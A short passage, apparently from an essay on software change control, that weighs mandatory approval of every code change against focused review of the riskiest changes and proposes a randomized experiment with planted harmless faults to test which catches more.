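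In the same 83 hours, reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 166 riskiest changes. If those changes contain half of the faults and careful reading catches 60% of that half, reviewers would find three faults a month. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a poor one against review. Requiring approval does establish who is responsible for a change, and accountability may make people more careful, but only if they have time to read what they approve.

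A company can test the objection on its own work. For three months, it could drop the approval requirement for a random half of its low-risk changes and plant harmless faults in both halves. If it stops about as many faults without human approval as with it, the approvals were only adding delay, and the reviewers' time is better spent on the payment code.
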